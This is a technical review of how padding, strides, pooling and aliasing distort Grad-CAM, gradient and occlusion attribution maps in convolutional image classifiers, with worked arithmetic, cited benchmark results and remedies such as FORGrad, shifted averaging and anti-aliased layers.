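corner-aligned                0  37.2  74.3  111.5  148.7  185.8    223
```

Ordinary upsampling draws every cell 15.5 pixels too far down and to the right, or 22 pixels along the diagonal. With corner alignment, the error grows steadily from 0 at the top left to 31 pixels along each axis at the bottom right. Both errors occur because uneven padding of a 224-pixel image leaves 31 pixels beyond the last centre and none before the first.

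A 225-pixel image solves the problem if the software aligns the corners when upsampling. ResNet-50 then produces an 8×8 grid with centres at 0, 32 and so on up to 224, the last pixel, so every value lands on its centre. Ordinary upsampling, which does not align the corners, draws the first and last cells 13.6 pixels too far inward, which squeezes the heatmap towards the middle.

VGG networks have no such shift. Their convolutions meet the padding condition, but each 2×2 pool without padding moves the centres by half a position. Over five pools this adds up to 0.5·(1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = 15.5 pixels, which is where ordinary upsampling places the first cell. Grad-CAM usually works on the layer before the fifth pool, where cells are 16 pixels apart and the offset is 7.5 pixels, which also matches ordinary upsampling.

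The same check works for TensorFlow-Slim's networks. Araujo and colleagues list each network's receptive field size r and its effective padding P, which is how far the first cell's field extends beyond the top or left edge of the image. The centre of that field is then at (r − 1)/2 − P.

| Network in TensorFlow-Slim | r | P | First centre | Shift under ordinary upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 212 | 90 | 15.5 | none |
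| ResNet-50 | 483 | 239 | 2 | 13.5 pixels down and right |
| MobileNet | 315 | 126 | 31 | 15.5 pixels up and left |

MobileNet's heatmaps shift in the opposite direction because SAME padding moves its kernel placements down and to the right. Two networks' heatmaps of the same photograph can therefore differ by 29 pixels along each axis, nearly a whole cell, even if the networks learned the same features.

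These shifts are calculated, and there seem to be no published measurements of them in trained networks. The calculation is most reliable for cells in the middle of the grid. The first cell's receptive field is centred on the outermost pixel, so half of the field lies outside the image and the pixels that affect the cell are, on average, much further in. Lopsided kernels could also move the effective centre by a few pixels.

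An error of 15.5 pixels is modest compared with an effective field whose standard deviation is over 60 pixels. But it has the same direction in every image, so averaging over images doesn't remove it. It matters most for small objects, and for tests that check whether the brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. In such a test, a VGG network would have a small advantage over a ResNet for reasons unrelated to either network's decisions.

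### Maps from earlier layers

An attribution map from an earlier layer loses less resolution and is shifted less. In ResNet-50, the map has 3,136 cells at the end of stage 1, each with a receptive field of 35 pixels, compared with 49 cells at the end of the final stage. Ordinary upsampling misplaces the cells of a padded network by (S − 1)/2 pixels, where S is the total stride up to that layer, so the shift is 7.5 pixels for stage 3, 3.5 for stage 2 and 1.5 for stage 1.

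Applying Grad-CAM at an early layer makes the heatmap noisier, because the gradient has already passed back through the later strided convolutions and picked up their checkerboard patterns. Early features are also less specific. A feature map that responds to vertical edges does so on both the object and the background, and Grad-CAM can't weight the two differently because it gives each feature map a single weight.

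Herdt and colleagues (2024) compared layers by deletion and insertion scores. The deletion test replaces pixels with grey, starting with those ranked highest in the map, and tracks the network's confidence in the correct category. A low average confidence is good because it means the first pixels removed were important. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a high average is good. The study covered two ordinary ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to an image, and a ResNet-18 that detects tumours.

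DeepLift, one of the attribution methods, compares a network's activations with those for a reference image (here, plain grey) and passes the differences backward. For DeepLift and the plain gradient, the table shows each method's best result at any layer and the stage where it occurred. Grad-CAM always used the last convolutional layer.

| Network and score | DeepLift | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
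|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, insertion | 0.679 (stage 2) | 0.559 (stage 4) | 0.648 |
| ResNet-34, deletion | 0.045 (stage 1) | 0.081 (stage 1) | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50, insertion | 0.706 (stage 3) | 0.531 (stage 3) | 0.684 |
| ResNet-50, deletion | 0.044 (stage 1) | 0.071 (stage 1) | 0.147 |

Maps computed at a hidden layer did best in six of the eight combinations of four networks and two scores. One of the two exceptions was the insertion score for the ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, where a map computed at the pixels did best. This may be because such training tends to make pixel gradients smoother.

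Deletion scores were best in stage 1, probably because destroying a few well-chosen details is enough to confuse a classifier. Insertion scores were best in later stages, where the maps cover broader regions that restore recognisable parts of the object. The best layer therefore depends on whether the question concerns details or whole parts.

The advantage over Grad-CAM is large for deletion but small for insertion, where the plain gradient did worse than Grad-CAM at every layer. The comparison also somewhat favours hidden layers, because it uses the best result from many layers and several noise-reducing variants but only one result from Grad-CAM. For the ImageNet networks, the best layer and variant were all chosen on the same 500 images. Part of a good deletion score may come from the architecture. When Herdt and colleagues replaced all of ResNet-34's learned weights with random ones,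 maps from stage 1 still had slightly better deletion scores than pure noise.

The same study shows the practical value of earlier layers with a network that marked tumours in 1,536-pixel images of stained tissue. The map at the pixels showed mostly edges and noise. The map from the last layer of the encoder, the part of the network that shrinks the image, covered the whole tumour, which the network's output already showed. With the checkerboard noise reduced, the map from stage 1 showed individual cell nuclei, and the maps from stages 2 and 3 showed structures formed by groups of nuclei. Reading the maps this way assumes that a hidden cell describes what lies beneath it in the image, as Herdt and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption is safer for a receptive field of a few dozen pixels than for one of several hundred.

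### Combining layers or shifted copies

Several methods try to combine the detail of early layers with the selectivity of late ones. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes LayerCAM as one of the most influential. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by the positive part of the gradient there, so an edge on the object can contribute to the heatmap while an equally strong edge in the background does not. It then merges maps from several layers.

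*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduced RefineCAM, which instead multiplies the maps pixel by pixel. It first computes a class activation map at a chosen early layer and at each of the later layers it uses, then enlarges them all to the size of the image by bilinear upsampling. A pixel with 0.9 in an early map and 0.1 in a late one ends up with 0.09, while a pixel with 0.6 in both gets 0.36. Background edges fade because their values in the late map are low.

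Domeniconi and colleagues tested this refinement on 1,000 ImageNet images using their own score, ARCC, which combines a test that removes pixels in order of importance with measures of how compact and consistent the map is. For ResNet-18, refinement raised the score of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, from 0.37 to 0.51, and that of LayerCAM from 0.52 to 0.55. The Grad-CAM++ score rose from 0.47 to 0.65 for ConvNeXt-Tiny but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 for the transformer Swin-Tiny. Refinement lowered the score of Guided Grad-CAM, which already contains pixel-level gradients, on all four networks tested.

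The unrefined maps in this comparison came from the shallowest stage, where class activation maps are noisiest. The results therefore show that later layers can reduce the noise in an early map, but not that the multiplied map is better than an ordinary map from the last layer. Multiplying numbers below 1 also tends to make a map more compact, which raises its ARCC score.

The fine detail in a RefineCAM map comes from the early layer's 56×56 grid, and only the variation within 4-pixel cells is interpolated. The coarse late map still determines the region. A sharp outline therefore shows where early features with a positive influence lie inside a roughly located region, but not that the decision depended on the outline. The product of the maps is zero wherever any one of them is zero, and Domeniconi and colleagues note that the method can't recover regions the original maps omit. In a padded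 ResNet the maps are also misaligned, because upsampling shifts the stage 4 map by 15.5 pixels and the stage 1 map by only 1.5. The product can therefore favour details about 14 pixels below and to the right of the correct ones.

Another approach is to keep the last layer and change the image. Augmented Grad-CAM, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, computes coarse maps for many transformed copies of an image and merges them into one finer map. For example, shifting the image by 0, 8, 16 or 24 pixels along each axis gives 16 copies, whose combined grids sample the image every 8 pixels instead of every 32. The extra values are new measurements because the network processes each copy separately. But each value still depends on a region well over 100 pixels wide, and neighbouring regions overlap almost completely, so the finer grid improves the position of a blob more than its sharpness.

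F-CAM trains an additional network to produce a full-resolution map, partly from general assumptions about images. Eshghi and colleagues credit F-CAM with better boundaries. However, some of that sharpness comes from the added network, and a boundary that follows the object closely may be a good segmentation without being evidence that the classifier used it.

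## How downsampling shows up in occlusion maps

Occlusion maps can contain grids like those in gradient maps, even though they need no backward pass. A network that is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours is also more sensitive to having those pixels covered. Whether a grid appears depends largely on the width of the covering square, or occluder, and on how far it moves between measurements.

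### The width of the occluder

Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels in a row, with weights 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. This is a simple version of the imbalance that Kim and colleagues measured in ResNets. If every pixel has the value 1 and the occluder replaces it with 0, the score falls by the sum of the weights under the occluder:

```
occluder width    fall in the score at successive positions

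1                 1  2  1  2  1  2
2                 3  3  3  3  3  3
3                 4  5  4  5  4  5
4                 6  6  6  6  6  6
```

An occluder 2 or 4 pixels wide always covers as many weak pixels as strong ones. An occluder 3 pixels wide covers one extra pixel, either weak or strong, so the map alternates between 4 and 5. On an image with the same weights along both axes, a 3×3 occluder lowers the output by 16, 20 or 25. The checkerboard is still there, but relative to their size these values vary much less than those for single pixels, which range from 1 to 4.

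When an occluder of width p moves one pixel to the right, it uncovers some pixel j and covers pixel j + p. The fall in the score therefore changes by

wⱼ₊ₚ − wⱼ

which is zero everywhere only if the weights repeat every p pixels. The fixed pattern of a whole network repeats at the total stride, so away from the borders, a width that is a multiple of the total stride cancels it. For ResNet-50, that means 32 or 64 pixels. A 16-pixel occluder would leave only the differences between one 16-pixel block and the next.

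Wide occluders also weaken the pattern when their width isn't a multiple of its period. Three layers with kernel 3 and stride 2 give the repeating path counts 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, which add up to 27. An occluder 35 pixels wide covers four full cycles and three more pixels, so the sum of the path counts it covers varies only between 116 and 120. Over both axes, the largest fall in the output is 7% greater than the smallest, whereas the path counts of single pixels vary by a factor of 25.

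Occluders of about this size are common. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. MATLAB's occlusion function uses 20% of the input size by default, or 45 pixels for a 224-pixel image. The fixed pattern should therefore be faint in most published occlusion maps and matter mainly when someone uses a small occluder to see fine detail.

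### The step between positions

To save time, software usually moves the occluder several pixels at a time, which samples the pattern instead of recording all of it. With the same eight path counts, a 4-pixel occluder gives falls of 13, 14, 15, 15, 14, 13, 12, 12 at successive pixels. A step of 8 pixels records 13 every time, so the map looks perfectly even. Starting two pixels later would give 15 every time. A step of 7 pixels gives:

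```
position             0   7  14  21  28  35  42  49  56

fall in the score   13  12  12  13  14  15  15  14  13
```

The map now has a slow wave that repeats every 56 pixels, or four times across a 224-pixel image, although the model's pattern repeats every 8 pixels. In general, the recorded values repeat after the least common multiple of the step and the pattern's period. Soft bands of this width are easier to mistake for image content than a checkerboard is. The bands are a prediction from arithmetic, and in a trained network an object would usually have a much larger effect.

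Moving the occluder in large steps also makes the map coarse. In an example from *Convolutional neural network based decoders for surface codes* (2023), a 4×4 occluder that moves 4 pixels at a time over a 28×28 image produces 7×7 values, the same number as a Grad-CAM map of ResNet-50.

Occlusion can add its own grid to the map when neighbouring occluder positions overlap. For example, *SlidingWindow*, a tool in xaitk-saliency for making occlusion masks, uses a width of 50 pixels and a step of 20 by default. Because the step does not divide the width, coverage is uneven, a problem noted in the tool's documentation. Away from the borders, the occluder covers each pixel 4, 6 or 9 times, the same counts as for a convolution with kernel size 5 and stride 2. If the software adds up the score changes at each pixel, the uneven coverage produces a grid that repeats every 20 pixels, whatever network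 is being tested.

Captum's *Occlusion*, a PyTorch implementation, avoids that grid by averaging the changes at each pixel. It can still weaken the bottom and right edges of the map, because it cuts off any part of the last occluder that extends past the image. With a 32-pixel occluder and a step of 20 on a 224-pixel image, the last position along each axis covers only 24 pixels, so the occluder in the bottom-right corner has 56% of the full area. The weak edges look like those from uneven padding, but they would appear even for a network with no downsampling.

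### What the occluder's size and edges add

For a linear model and a flat image, an occlusion map is the gradient map blurred with a square kernel as wide as the occluder. Muzellec and colleagues found less fine detail in occlusion maps than in gradient maps, and this blurring must account for some of the difference. A smooth occlusion map is therefore poor evidence that the network's sensitivity is smooth.

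In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) showed how much the occluder's size can affect the map. They tested occluders 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image of a tennis ball against a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, the three smallest occluders produced blank maps because the network still recognised the partly covered ball. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the map highlighted a square that grew with the occluder and became larger than the ball.

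On ImageNet photographs, changing the occluder's width from 53 to 52 or 54 pixels left the maps almost identical, yet their scores for locating the object varied by about 10% of the mean. The fixed pattern probably explains little of this variation. All five main widths are odd, so none cancels a 1, 2, 1, 2 pattern, but with a 53-pixel occluder the falls in the output would be 79 and 80, a difference of about 1%.

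In a linear model, adding the maps from small occluders gives the map from a larger one. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which replaces patches with sampled pixel values, found that maps at different patch sizes are not simple averages of one another. Real networks thus depart noticeably from the linear model, and the rule about matching the total stride can fail.

The occluder's edges provide an example. Take two filters with weights −1, 1 and 1, −1 that move two pixels at a time, apply a ReLU to each, and add up all the outputs. The windows cover pixels 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on. On a row of ones, the total is zero, because there are no edges. An occluder of zeros changes it as follows:

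| Pixels covered | Total response |
|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 0 |
| 4, 5 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 1 |

Here the 2-pixel occluder produces an alternating map and the 3-pixel occluder an even one, the reverse of the linear case. The edges of the 2-pixel occluder are either both inside windows, where the filters respond to them, or both between windows, where they don't. The 3-pixel occluder always has one edge inside a window and one between windows. In this model, all the response comes from edges that the occluder created.

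Covering part of an image with a plain square can also make the whole image unlike the training data. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, a 2025 study of *Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification*, points out that networks give unreliable predictions on such images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) instead fills the covered region with plausible content. This should weaken the artificial edges, but it also makes the map depend on the content used as filling. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends reporting the number, size and step of the masks, which would also let readers compare them with the network's total stride.

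### Covering the largest value in a pooling window

Max pooling is another case in which the effects of covering pixels do not add up. Suppose a 2×2 window has 5 and 4 in its top row and 1 and 0 in its bottom row, and covering a value replaces it with 0:

| Values covered | Output | Fall in the output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 and 4 | 1 | 4 |
| all four | 0 | 5 |

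The gradient of the max-pooling output is 1 for the 5 and 0 for the other three values. Covering one value at a time gives the same scores here only because the two largest values differ by 1. If the second-largest value were 2 instead of 4, covering the 5 would lower the output by 3, but its gradient would still be 1. The gradient therefore doesn't show how close the other values are to the largest one. Covering single values does measure this, but it gives the 4 a score of 0 even though the 4 keeps the output high when the 5 is covered.

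*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this limitation formally. If f is the score and P(x) is the image x with one patch replaced, occlusion gives that patch the score

f(x) − f(P(x))

Occlusion measures a patch's effect when everything else is present and ignores every other combination of covered and uncovered patches. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added. For a max-pooling window containing 5, 4, 1 and 0, this method divides the first unit of output equally among the 5, 4 and 1, divides the next three units equally between the 5 and 4, and assigns the last unit to the 5. The resulting Shapley values are 2.83, 1.83, 0.33 and 0. Proportional redistribution, the backward rule that gives each value its share of the window's total, produces fairly close results of 2.5, 2, 0.5 and 0.

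A larger occluder can cover the 5 and 4 together, but then its alignment with the pooling windows matters. Suppose the same four values fill every window of a feature map. A 2×2 occluder that moves one position at a time lowers the sum of the outputs by:

```
5 1 5 1
4 1 4 1
5 1 5 1
4 1 4 1
```

The occluder is as wide as the stride, so it covers one 5, one 4, one 1 and one 0 wherever it lies. With average pooling, the fall would be 2.5 everywhere. With max pooling, the fall depends on whether the covered 5 and 4 belong to the same window. Real feature maps vary from window to window, so the result would be less regular.

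Such backup values may help explain why occlusion maps made with small patches often fail to highlight objects. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) found that the result depends strongly on how many pixels are removed together, and that only larger patches make the map focus on the main subject. Methods such as RISE cover several random regions at once, which captures some of the regions' combined effects but requires many more runs of the network.

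### Sensitivity to small shifts

An object's position relative to the stride matters for the same reason as an occluder's. According to the sampling theorem, a layer that keeps one value in every s can represent only waves at least 2s positions long. Shorter waves reappear as false longer ones, and this aliasing causes the 56-pixel bands. A stride of 2 therefore avoids aliasing only if the feature map has no detail finer than four positions, and ordinary networks do nothing to guarantee this.

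*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives the example of a filter that responds only when a part of an object is exactly at its centre. At stride 1, the response moves with the object, and the sum over the feature map stays the same. At stride 2, the filter responds when the part is on an even pixel but not when it is on an odd one. Azulay and Weiss tested the classifiers of the time by shrinking photographs, placing them in a larger frame and shifting them by one pixel. In some set-ups, the predicted category changed in nearly 30% of cases. The rate was much lower for ordinary crops, which resemble the training images.

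Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, separated max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then deleting every second result. Only the deletion causes the problem:

```
input                   max pooling, width 2, stride 2

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1         0 1 0 1
0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0         1 1 1 1
```

Zhang measured the feature maps of a VGG network and found that they moved exactly with the image only when the shift was a multiple of the total stride, which doubled at each downsampling layer. The fixed pattern in an occlusion map repeats at this same distance. As a remedy, Zhang proposed computing the pooling or convolution at stride 1, then blurring the feature map before subsampling it.

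Later networks are more stable, but small shifts still affect them. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, shifted the crop taken from a larger photograph by one pixel, as if a camera had turned slightly. A random shift changed ResNet-50's predicted category in 5.5% of cases, and at least one such shift changed it for about 14% of images. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of images, the figures were 2.4% and about 7%.

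These crops also gain and lose a column or row of pixels at the edges, so aliasing may not cause every change. One network in the comparison, AFC, has layers designed to prevent aliasing, and at least one shift changed its predicted category for only about 3% of images. That suggests aliasing causes much of ResNet-50's instability, although the two networks differ in other ways.

In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) made a closer comparison by changing the layers of the transformer XCiT and retraining it. In the small version, the share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 91.4% to 99.5%, while accuracy fell from 82.0% to 81.8%. The shifts were circular, with pixels that left one side of the image returning on the other, so they added no new content. The new design also replaced zero padding with circular padding, which suits this test, so preventing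 aliasing may not account for all of the gain. *UNet-AF* (2026) still gives aliasing in pooling and upsampling layers as the main reason standard convolutional networks don't respond consistently to shifts.

Large commercial models can be unstable too. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels and asked two models the same questions about them. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The companies have not published enough about these models for anyone to attribute the changes to downsampling.

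These results mean that moving the occluder by a pixel can change the score even when it covers nearly the same content. The effect is probably smaller than for a shift of the whole image, because only the pixels along the occluder's edges change. Averaging several maps whose occluder starting positions differ by a few pixels would reduce the effect.

### A traffic light moved across the image

For *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh and colleagues reversed the occlusion test by adding an object to a plain image instead of covering one in a photograph. Their detector had found a traffic light in one video frame and missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly up or down. In one such scene, a clearly visible light scored just 7%, but the score became high again when the whole scene was shifted up or down.

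To map the problem, they placed a traffic light at many positions on a plain image and recorded the detection score for each. The detector missed the light in a horizontal band across the upper part of the image. They traced the band to zero padding, which creates lines in the feature maps even when the input is empty. At the affected positions, these lines raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light". The map therefore correctly shows a blind spot in the detector.

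With mirror padding, the detector also found lights in the former blind spot. Retraining with this padding raised average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 49.6% to 57% when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half. A faint periodic variation remained in the score map. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute it to the detector's anchors, a fixed grid of 45×80 positions from which it predicts boxes.

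That grid results from downsampling, since each anchor is one cell of a late feature map. A light centred on an anchor may be easier to detect than one between two anchors. Aliasing in the strided layers could also cause variation that repeats at the same distance, because the anchors are one total stride apart, so the scan can't separate the two explanations.

An ordinary occlusion map would be almost blank around a light in the blind band, because covering the light can't lower a score that is already near zero. Moving the light, or the whole scene, by a few pixels would show that the detector can recognise it.

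## Remedies: filtering the gradient and replacing the layer

Some remedies smooth the gradient and leave the network as it is. Others replace the layers that cause the pattern, which also changes the network that the map describes. Both produce cleaner maps, but these can less accurately show what the original network responds to.

### Filtering with FORGrad

Muzellec and colleagues built FORGrad on the premise that the high frequencies in a gradient are mostly noise. The method computes the gradient at every pixel, takes its Fourier transform, removes all frequencies above a cut-off σ and applies the inverse transform. The attribution method then uses this filtered gradient in place of the original.

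Muzellec and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method. They made maps for 1,280 ImageNet images at cut-offs from 224, which removes nothing, down to almost 0, and kept the cut-off with the highest average faithfulness (the insertion score minus the deletion score).

For a ResNet50 and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, the best cut-off was 10. At 5 the maps became too diffuse to read. A 224-pixel image can hold at most 112 cycles of a wave along each axis, so the cut-off is presumably the full width of the band, and a value of 10 keeps waves of up to 5 cycles, which are at least 45 pixels long. Even a pattern that repeats every 32 pixels has 7 cycles across the image, so the filter removes every grid that the strides can cause. It also removes nearly everything else, leaving about 100 independent values,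 compared with 50,176 in the original gradient and 49 in a Grad-CAM map.

The table shows each method's faithfulness on a second set of 1,280 images and its computing time. Several of the methods combine many gradients. Integrated gradients averages them along a path from a blank image to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the photograph with random noise added. SquareGrad averages the squared gradients over such copies, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Guided backpropagation uses a single backward pass and blocks negative gradients at each ReLU.

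| Method on ResNet50 | Original | With FORGrad | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 41 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | | 5 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | | 368 |
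| RISE | 0.41 | | 626 |

Filtering brings the plain gradient's score close to Grad-CAM's and raises SmoothGrad's above Grad-CAM's. RISE still has the highest score but takes 13 times as long as filtered SmoothGrad.

Using a second set of images guards against a cut-off that suits only the first set, but the cut-off may still suit only this particular score. Two other measures gave mixed results for the plain gradient. The correlation between the map's values and the effect of removing random groups of pixels hardly changed (0.40 before, 0.39 after). The map's sensitivity to noise in the image improved from 0.67 to 0.53, but almost any blurring would make a map less sensitive to noise.

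The benefit also depends on the network. Averaged over the seven gradient methods in the table, faithfulness rose by 0.057 for ResNet50, 0.046 for ConvNeXt and 0.019 for a vision transformer. The transformer's plain gradient gained only 0.01. On ConvNeXt, integrated gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. Filtering shouldn't lower the score on the images used to choose the cut-off, because "no filtering" was one of the options, so a good cut-off for one set of images evidently doesn't always suit another. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* criticises FORGrad because it uses one cut-off for all images and can only suppress high frequencies. With a single cut-off, the gradient is filtered as heavily for a photograph whose category depends on a fine texture as for one that shows a large, plain object.

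SmoothGrad reached 0.37 when Muzellec and colleagues filtered the gradient, but only 0.32 when they filtered the finished attribution maps. This is probably because many methods take absolute values at the end. Gradients of 1, −1, 1, −1 average to zero, but their absolute values average to 1, so filtering after this step turns rapidly alternating gradients into a false bright area.

### Averaging over blocks, shifts and noise

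A simpler filter replaces each pixel with the average of a block as wide as the total stride S. Every such block contains each phase exactly once, so the averaging cancels a fixed pattern, as an occluder of that width does.

In terms of frequencies, an average over S pixels multiplies a wave of frequency f by

sin(πSf) / (S · sin(πf))

which is zero at 1/S, 2/S and every other multiple of 1/S that isn't a whole number. A pattern that repeats every S pixels contains only these frequencies and a constant, so only the constant survives. Kinoshita and Kiya use the same fact when they require a strided kernel to contain a block of equal weights as wide as the stride.

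Averaging cancels the pattern exactly only where the image content contributes evenly, because the pattern multiplies the rest of the gradient instead of adding to it. Suppose the pattern is 1, 2, 1, 2 and the content is 6 on an object and 0 beside it. Averaging over two pixels gives 9 inside the object. A block that straddles the object's edge gives 3 if the pattern is 1 at the last object pixel and 6 if it is 2. Some of the grid can therefore remain along outlines.

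Cancelling the patterns fully in ResNet-50 requires 32-pixel blocks, which leave the map with little more detail than a Grad-CAM map. Blocks of 4 pixels are a reasonable compromise because they cancel the patterns from the two strided layers nearest the image, which matter most. No block size corrects the weak bottom and right edges, because they don't repeat.

Averaging maps from shifted copies of the image can cancel the pattern without blurring the map. If the pattern repeats every S pixels, we shift the image by every combination of 0 to S − 1 pixels along the two axes, shift each resulting map back and average them. Each part of the image then falls once on each position in the pattern. This takes S² backward passes, or 16 for a 4-pixel pattern and 1,024 for a 32-pixel one. The network may respond somewhat differently to each shifted copy, so the averaged map describes the network's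 average behaviour over these small shifts.

SmoothGrad's random noise works differently. It changes the values of pixels but not their positions:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε) over random ε

According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, averaging gradients over about 50 noisy copies of the image generally gives readable maps when the noise has a standard deviation of 5% to 20% of the pixel range. This works well on the irregular spikes from max pooling. When two values in a window are almost equal, the noise changes which one is the maximum, so on average they share the gradient, much as they would under proportional redistribution. But the gradient of a strided convolution doesn't depend on its input, so a pattern such as 1, 2, 1, 2 is the same for every copy and remains in the average.

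Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that any such perturbation acts as a low-pass filter. A grid could still survive in the attribution map, because the frequencies in their proof are not those of the map itself. FORGrad improved SmoothGrad's faithfulness more than any other method's, which also suggests that SmoothGrad leaves fine patterns behind. *DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers, also averages over noisy copies. It first extracts an "equivariant" part of the network's response, meaning one that moves with the image, instead of averaging raw gradients. That extraction is better suited than the noise to removing a grid that stays fixed when the image moves.

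### Herdt and colleagues' three methods

Other remedies change the backward pass at the layer where the pattern arises. An early one, described in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017), sets the stride to 1 during the backward pass and enlarges the incoming signal to fit. A 3-wide kernel with stride 2, for instance, produces four outputs from nine positions, so the backward pass normally adds four copies of the kernel to the row. At stride 1 there would be seven outputs, so the method stretches the four incoming values to seven and adds seven copies. Every position away from the ends then receives all three weights. This reduced the grids in guided-backpropagation maps, but the result is no longer a derivative of the network's output.

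Herdt and colleagues compared three methods in 2024, all for maps computed at hidden layers:

- The backward hook takes the gradient that a strided convolution passes back, makes four copies shifted by 0 or 1 positions along each axis, and averages them. The network's predictions don't change.
- The forward hook shifts the layer's input in the same four ways, runs the convolution on each version and averages the outputs. This evens out the gradient too, but it also changes the predictions.
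- The bilinear surrogate replaces the convolution with a 3×3 convolution at stride 1, a bilinear downsampling step and another 3×3 convolution at stride 1. Herdt and colleagues trained these new layers for ten epochs to reproduce the output of the convolution they replace, with the rest of the network frozen.

The backward hook averages the gradient over blocks of 2×2 positions. A gradient of 1, 2, 1, 2 becomes 1.5 everywhere, and the gradient from the kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 becomes 0.5 everywhere. The averaging also fills the gaps that 1×1 convolutions with stride 2 leave. But the hook's shifts all go in one direction, so each modified layer moves the gradient by half a position. In ResNet-50, a map at the end of stage 1 would be displaced by 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 pixels along each axis. Values shifted past one edge of the map also reappear at the opposite edge.

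All three methods leave the first strided convolution unchanged, because it comes before the hidden layers where Herdt and colleagues computed their maps. They also leave the max pooling layer unchanged. A map computed at the pixels would therefore still contain the pattern from these two layers, which are the nearest to the image.

The table gives the main results. Total variation sums the differences between neighbouring positions after rescaling each map so that its overall strength doesn't matter. The changes in insertion and deletion are for DeepLift maps, averaged over three ImageNet networks and their hidden layers.

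| Measure | Surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) | 73.12% | 73.29% | 53.25% |
| ResNet50 accuracy (originally 76.15%) | 76.05% | 76.15% | 73.00% |
| Fall in total variation, gradient maps | 12.6% | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| Fall in total variation, DeepLift maps | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| Change in insertion score (higher is better) | +2.1% | +0.8% | −7.0% |
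| Change in deletion score (lower is better) | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

The forward hook gives the smoothest maps but the worst scores, so smoothness is not a measure of quality. Because convolution is linear, averaging its outputs over four shifted inputs is the same as blurring the input first. Except at the borders, the forward hook therefore inserts the simplest of Kinoshita and Kiya's fixed smoothing layers into an already trained network. Networks trained with that layer became more accurate, but ResNet34, whose weights were trained without it, lost 20 percentage points of accuracy.

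The deletion losses look large as percentages because deletion scores are small. The best hidden-layer DeepLift maps of ResNet34 and ResNet50 score about 0.69 for insertion and 0.045 for deletion. At those levels, the surrogate would improve insertion by 0.015 and worsen deletion by 0.005, while the backward hook would improve insertion by 0.006 and worsen deletion by 0.007. On FORGrad's combined score, the surrogate would come out slightly ahead and the backward hook about even.

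Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the backward hook first, since it needs no training, and then training a surrogate if the maps prove useful. However, a surrogate's map explains the surrogate's predictions, and the surrogate may rely on different parts of the input than the original network does, even though their predictions are close (for ResNet34, the probability of the correct category differs by 0.024 on average). Suppose a layer uses only the first of two neighbouring values, and its replacement uses their average. On images where the neighbours are nearly equal, the outputs nearly match, but changing the second value affects only the replacement. Each output of a surrogate layer can also depend on an 8×8 patch of the layer's input, compared with 3×3 for the convolution it replaces, so the map can highlight positions that the original layer never used.

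### Layers changed before training

Designers can avoid the pattern by choosing different downsampling layers. Average pooling with windows as wide as the stride gives every position an equal share of the gradient. Zhang's anti-aliased layers blur the feature map before subsampling it, and the two steps together form a strided convolution with fixed weights. With weights of [1, 1] or [1, 2, 1] and a stride of 2, both phases have the same sum, so this convolution cannot produce the grid. However, Zhang's version of max pooling still selects a maximum in every window, so some irregular spikes should remain.

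Kinoshita and Kiya's fixed smooth layer puts the blur before the strided convolution instead. The simplest blur is a block of equal weights, and convolving the block with itself gives smoother versions. They tested the plain block on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 86.2% and ResNet-101's from 85.2% to 86.3%. They trained without the usual random crops and flips, which improve accuracy by themselves, so the gains might be smaller in ordinary training. They confirmed that the layer removed the checkerboard from a gradient but did not score any attribution maps.

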